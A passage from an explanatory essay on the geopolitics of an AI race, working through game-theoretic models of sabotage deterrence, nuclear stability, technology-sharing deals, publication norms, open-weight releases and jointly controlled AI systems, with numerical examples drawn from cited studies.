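Under the revised payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or waiting if its rival waits, and better by racing if its rival races. It should therefore race unless it is certain that its rival won't, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from these payoffs that racing is no longer the dominant choice. The last column is a stag hunt, in which each state does better to wait if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the payoffs only to rank the outcomes.

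They doubt that a state could achieve dominance because it may require a large lead. A state whose AI is one step ahead may gain little military advantage, even if being fifteen steps ahead would be decisive. Rivals could prevent such a gap by stealing the leader's model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3, while keeping out the most capable states requires level 5. A sudden acceleration in AI research could open a larger gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate its rivals.

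Nuclear weapons make conquest harder still. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even far better AI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear power. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, and nobody could test the operation beforehand. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, rapid growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

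Fearon's argument weakens the case for preventive war because AI would change a nuclear power's chances of surviving by much less than in the ten-year example, and because a nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half of what was at stake. The argument is weaker for non-nuclear states and for territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend, since better AI could still determine who wins in those cases.

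Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident that nuclear deterrence would hold, because AI might make missiles and submarines easier to locate. Fearon expects threatened states to respond with decoys and other countermeasures, though he accepts that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. In another chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state may attack if it thinks, even wrongly, that a rival is about to make its nuclear weapons useless.

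Mueller also suggests that China might not want to attack American AI projects, because it may prefer to let US companies go first and then put their discoveries to better use. Spying would serve that strategy, while sabotage could destroy the research China hoped to copy.

### When only missiles would work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in deterrence because it could gain time for safety work, but they mainly worry that milder forms of sabotage may stop working. AI companies will probably improve their security, perhaps using AI to fix software flaws, and better surveillance will make covert operations harder. A rival might then have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing. Better security would also make the leader's model harder to steal, so the lead might last longer just as rivals lost the safer ways to end it.

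Security that is too weak is also dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that projects need enough security to keep advanced AI from terrorists, but not so much that rival states can't observe or sabotage the projects. Nobody has shown that one level of security can meet both requirements. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high, but they think the risk of losing control of AI would be lower than if the US government raced to build it.

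Some critics think the threat already lacks credibility. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the proposal's weaknesses. A later essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the US nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and colleagues have three replies to such objections:

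- Hardening AI projects is slow and expensive. A rival may therefore have time to act before the work is finished, although this is truer of underground buildings than of software, which AI could help secure quickly.
- A state could threaten something other than the AI project. But destroying a port, for instance, would not stop the project. The attacker would risk retaliation without removing the danger, so this threat is harder to believe than one against the project itself.
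- The standoff only has to be temporary. This largely concedes the point that it can't last, and makes its value depend on what states do with the extra time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war. They prefer international agreements backed by inspections and penalties.

### Red lines, hidden computing and false alarms

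A threat to sabotage any "bid for dominance" is clear only if both sides know what counts as such a bid. AI progress has no obvious equivalent of a nuclear test, and the same data centre can serve hospitals, weapons designers and AI researchers. Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up AI research, so a red line there would come too late. A vague line encourages a state to advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, even if together they would change who wins a war.

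Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, would tie penalties to written safety standards and independent checks. A state that violated the standards could first lose access to new chips or have its existing chips shut down remotely, with military force reserved for extreme cases. States would know better how to avoid punishment under such rules than under a general threat against dominance.

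Sabotage also becomes less effective as dangerous AI needs less computing power. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a system that takes 100,000 processors today will take 12,500 in two years. Developers may learn to spread the work across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect threats against large data centres to slow AI progress for a time but not stop it. Brundage proposes that states account for how they use their computing power, which would show how much of it remains unexplained. This would work best while advanced chips still come from a few suppliers.

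Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if secret bids were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival is making one. If intelligence services detect 90% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years, about 73% of their alarms will be false. Attacking after every alarm would usually mean hitting a rival that had kept to the rules. Waiting for better evidence would reduce this danger but give a real bid more time to succeed.

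The target can also make mistakes. When a training run fails, its owner may not know whether a software fault or sabotage caused the failure. Mueller notes that covert attacks weaken the threat of retaliation because the victim may not be able to identify the attacker. The victim might then let sabotage go unpunished or punish an innocent country.

Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI itself, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Openness would reduce false alarms. But speed also makes the shift in power more sudden, and in Powell's model sudden shifts lead the declining side to attack. Her argument therefore supports openness better than it supports speed.

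States can also try to make a rival's success less threatening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the US make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Suppose such defences meant the declining state's chance of winning fell from 70% to 60% instead of to 30%. It could then get up to 100 + 9 × 64 = 676 by waiting, compared with 630 by attacking. Peace would be possible without either side having to watch or threaten the other's data centres.

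## When sharing the technology slows the race

A leader can share some of its technology instead of trying to hold a rival back with export controls or sabotage. Sharing leaves the rival with less to gain by racing. But the rival may use what it gets to catch up, and the technology may also reach people who would misuse it.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that are trying to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. One state starts ahead. In each period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. In every later period, a discovery earns a state α if only that state has it, and α/2 if both do. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states.

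The leader can offer the laggard a deal: the laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. Under the deal, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. The deal also reduces accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard copies designs that already work.

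In one example, α is 0.9, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gets 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Each state loses an average of 0.25 per period to accidents for every state that does research. A payoff in the next period counts 95% as much as one now.

1. The laggard would not give up by itself, however far behind it was. A period of research costs it 1.25, including the harm from its own accidents. A discovery would earn it 0.45 per period, worth 8.55 today, so a 40% chance of one is worth 3.42.
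2. The leader would save 8.55 by keeping a discovery that it had promised to hand over. The race that followed would cost it 11.66 if the agreed gap was one discovery, 9.35 if it was two, and 8.05 if it was three, because a laggard further behind is less likely to win.
3. The laggard gains more from racing when it is close, since it then has a real chance of overtaking.

Solving the model for these numbers gives each side's gain from keeping the deal:

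| Gap, in discoveries | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 |

A deal works for both the leader and the laggard only when the gap between them is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can make a deal possible, although in most racing models they make the race worse. If the loser lost 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader wouldn't fear a race enough to keep its side of the deal.

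The leader prefers exclusion when the laggard poses little threat. If α were below about 0.33, a laggard far enough behind would stop its research without a deal, so the leader could keep everything. Even if the laggard would continue, the leader does better by sharing nothing when the laggard is unlikely to win and its accidents do little harm. By this reasoning, a shrinking American lead would make the United States more willing to share AI technology with China, and China less willing to stop in return.

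The leader could also offer money, but its lead would then grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader stopped paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the money from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. This advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off, though in some other cases only money works.

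A promise to share the winnings could also slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers "windfall clauses", which oblige the winner to give away part of its prize. If the prize is worth 10 and the winner has to give the loser 40%, the winner keeps 6 and the loser gets 4, so a party can gain at most 2 by racing, instead of 10. Such clauses are hard to enforce because the winner may be strong enough to ignore them.

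### When the follower cheats

If the rival can continue its research in secret, sharing may only speed that research up. The rival may then win the race, and if its research fails, it still receives the leader's discoveries. But Stafford and Trager find that the rival does better to save the cost of research and wait for the leader to share its next discovery if the breakthrough is many periods away, or if accidents are likely or damaging. An accident would also reveal the secret research.

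The leader can cheat by hiding discoveries. To address this, the two sides could agree that the leader will hand over technology every few periods, whatever it has found. This works under some conditions, but a leader with a long run of bad luck would eventually have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard could not tell bad luck from cheating.

Stafford and Trager compare their deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that mainly aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries without such weapons objected to agreeing not to build them for nothing in return, and several were close to being able to build them. The final 1968 text promised these countries help with civilian nuclear energy, and in exchange they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons,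 but only nine have done so. Military alliances also explain part of this restraint.

The same history supports the main objection to sharing. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers gave aid only to countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. Aid without conditions therefore looks riskier than aid tied to commitments and inspections.

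Harmless help is harder to define for AI. A method that makes a model better at writing software may also make it better at breaking into computers. A leader could instead offer access to a finished service, which would reveal less about how to build one. But the leader could cut off that access at any time, as the US order against Anthropic's models did in June 2026. The follower would therefore have less reason to rely on the deal.

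### Publishing every finding at once

Gan finds that if racing labs immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, they could slow to the pace a common rule would set, without agreeing on speed. In his model, labs move too fast because they compete for the prize and fail to account for some of the danger. Immediate publication removes both causes, since all the labs then work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time.

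Suppose one of N labs does slightly less research.

1. Its rivals fall behind by exactly as much as it does, so its chance of winning the prize stays at 1/N.
2. Every lab's AI becomes safer, because they all use the same findings. The lab therefore counts the full reduction in danger, V for each month of delay, instead of V/N.
3. It gets its payoff later, which costs it r for each month of delay.

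The lab supplies only 1/N of the research, so its cut delays everyone by only 1/N as much as the same cut by all the labs would. But this shrinks the benefit and the cost equally:

(1/N) × V ≥ (1/N) × r, or V ≥ r

This condition applies under a common rule. If the labs no longer competed for the prize but each kept its own separate technology, the threshold for three labs would be three times as high. They would then put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, compared with 0.06% under full publication.

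Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start. If it finished three months before two level rivals, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33.3% to 38.5%.
- **Private research.** A lab that keeps some findings to itself can again get ahead of the others, so it has a reason to speed up.
- **Foreign readers.** Labs abroad can read the findings without publishing their own. Gan's model leaves them out.

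The result could reverse if a foreign lab reads everything and publishes nothing. That lab would have the shared knowledge plus its own, so its rivals would be helping it to win. The model includes only the danger from the labs' own development, but publication could also teach terrorists and criminals how to build dangerous systems. Publishing only safety findings would avoid much of this danger, but labs could still compete on capability.

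### Why a lab far behind gives its model away

Companies that release open-weight models do something more limited, because the weights of a finished model don't reveal the next one. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when such a release helps a lab in the race itself. In their model, a lab's payoff is its own position minus the position of its best-placed rival. A lab that opens its model gains from outsiders' improvements and from a better reputation among recruits, but its rivals can learn from the model too. It does better to open if

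its own gain > the rise in the best rival's position

The best rival may be a different lab before and after the release. In this invented example, lab A is at 100, B at 95 and C at 60, and each would gain 5 by opening its model:

| Lab that opens | Its own position | Its best rival's position | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 105 | 95 → 107 | 5 → −2 |
| B | 95 → 100 | 100 → 107 | −5 → −7 |
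| C | 60 → 65 | 100 → 101 | −40 → −36 |

Only C gains, because the leader has little to learn from a model far weaker than its own. C can therefore collect outsiders' improvements while giving up almost nothing.

C might still open its model only partly. Suppose a fourth lab at 70 would gain 50 from a full release. If C releases about 61% of what it knows, the fourth lab catches up with A. Until then, the fourth lab's gains do not hurt C, because A is still C's best rival. After that, the fourth lab becomes C's best rival, and each further release helps that lab far more than it helps C.

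A shortage of computing power gave Moonshot AI another reason to open Kimi K3 in July 2026. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the shortage led the company to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model. Releasing the weights would let other companies run Kimi K3 on their own machines. A large gain of this kind can make opening a model worthwhile even for a lab close to the leaders. Alibaba and MiniMax also announced in August that they would open new models (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*).

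American companies have been less consistent. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark in April 2026, while OpenAI publishes some open-weight models and keeps its best ones closed. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), Meta wanted other companies to build on its software so that it could more easily add improvements to its own products. A company can therefore gain from openness without trying to lead in AI, a possibility that the model of Mladenovic and colleagues leaves out.

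Xu and colleagues study a different trade-off, in which openness makes it cheaper for customers to adapt a company's AI model but can also make it cheaper for them to switch to a competitor's. If customers learn little from using the model, the company opens it fully and charges a high fee before they leave. If they learn enough to be worth keeping, the company makes the model less open. If they learn a great deal that would be useless with another model, the company can cut its fee and make the model more open again, though not fully. A law requiring full openness can therefore leave customers worse off at first, despite the extra information, because a company that can no longer keep them may raise its fee.

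### Do open models slow the leaders?

Open models could slow the race by reducing what the winner can charge, but so far they seem to have reduced it only a little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, a 2026 analysis, finds that many customers still pay closed labs several times the price of an open model, partly because switching is expensive and partly because they want a supplier they can hold responsible. Use of both kinds of model has grown. But some US companies have moved work to cheaper Chinese models, so the closed labs' advantage may not last.

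Open models also help labs that are behind, which can make the race closer. In many of the theoretical models of racing, competitors take less care when the race is closer. If the prize stays large while the gap shrinks, open release would speed up the race.

The objection about dangerous abilities is strongest for open-weight models. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use one for cyberattacks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes concerns that users can also remove a model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy if someone finds a flaw. Supporters reply that open models spread the benefits of AI and limit the power of large companies. That is a good reason to release the weights of models whose misuse would do little harm, but the developer cannot undo the release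 if a model later proves dangerous.

A lab's self-interest offers only partial protection. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, labs near the front often keep their AI systems closed, and those systems are usually the most capable. But Kimi K3 was both capable and open. President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks China's government has not decided how to balance the two.

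### When there is enough for everyone

Sharing might also become easier because AI creates so much to share. Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian goal alignment*, asks what two rivals would do if they expected total resources to grow a thousandfold. He assumes that each rival values every doubling of its resources equally, so value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Suppose two rivals each have half of everything today, and advanced AI would increase the total. One of them can accept half of the larger total or try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the resulting conflict leaves both with what they have now.

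If the total grows by half, an equal share multiplies a rival's resources by 1.5, which is worth ln 1.5 = 0.41. A 90% share multiplies them by 2.7, which is worth 0.99. Trying to grab the 90% share is therefore the better choice if its chance of success is above 0.41/0.99, or 41%. If the total grows a thousandfold, the two shares are worth 6.91 and 7.50, so the grab is better only if its chance of success is above 92%.

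A successful grab adds 0.59 in both cases, so abundance does not make the extra 40% worth less on this scale. It does make the equal share too valuable to risk. Drexler thinks real people would value the extra less than the scale implies, since doubling an ordinary income matters more to most people than doubling a vast fortune.

The result depends on what a rival wants. With the same shares and the same cost of failure, the grab pays above these chances of success:

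| What the rival values | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling equally | 41% | 92% |
| Each unit equally | 29% | 56% |
| Only its share of the total | Any chance | Any chance |

A rival with an open-ended aim, such as building as many computers as possible, may value each unit equally and would then gamble at much worse odds. A rival that cares only about its share has half today and would still have half after a failed attempt to seize more, so it loses nothing by trying. If failure would reduce its share to 10%, it would need a chance of success above 50%, however large the total.

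Moral aims can be open-ended too. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers the view that many futures that seem wonderful fall far short of the best possible one. Anyone who holds this view should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of one of these lesser futures. Abundance would not persuade them to accept a fair share if that share led to a lesser future.

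Drexler's argument assumes that rivals treat the whole expansion as one decision. If about the same total growth came as ten doublings, and a rival looked only one doubling ahead, a grab would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeded 54%. In his 2018 talk, he therefore proposed that experts from rival countries draft agreements before the growth begins, while leaders still find it hard to believe in.

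Drexler accepts that abundance does little for people who want power over others. It also does not protect a party's share of the resources, since a rival with more could later use them to attack. He thinks defences could solve this problem even when the parties are unequal, but says the question needs more work.

### One system with several owners

Rivals could make their shares more secure by jointly controlling one AI system. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose designing systems that account for several owners' beliefs and values, which would reduce the pressure to be first. The owners would have to prefer this to having separate systems. Otherwise, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) warns, two nations would build competing machines instead of a joint one.

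An equal split may not be enough to prevent a race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that a party that expects to win may prefer to race. Suppose two states both put the chance that a race ends in disaster at 30%, and each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a prize of 100 if it doesn't. Each expects 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 from racing. A safe joint project that split the prize equally would give each only 50, so they race.

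Rival states can use their disagreement to reach a deal. If each is 80% sure that its own approach to AI is better, the joint system could give 80 units of benefit to the state whose approach turns out to be better and 20 to the other. Each then expects 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 units, which is more than it expects from racing. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows more generally that owners with different beliefs prefer a system that accounts for those differences. Critch and Krueger suggest a simpler version, in which rivals first try to agree on who would probably win and then give that side slightly more influence.

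Once the better approach is known, the state left with 20 may want to start its own project. The deal lasts only if that state could no longer catch up or if the others could stop it. Joint control also requires that engineers can make an AI system serve even one owner reliably. Rivals can share a system without giving anyone else its weights, so dangerous abilities would spread less than under open release. But a fault in that system would affect all its owners. Companies that ran it together could also use it against their customers, so competition law might forbid the arrangement.
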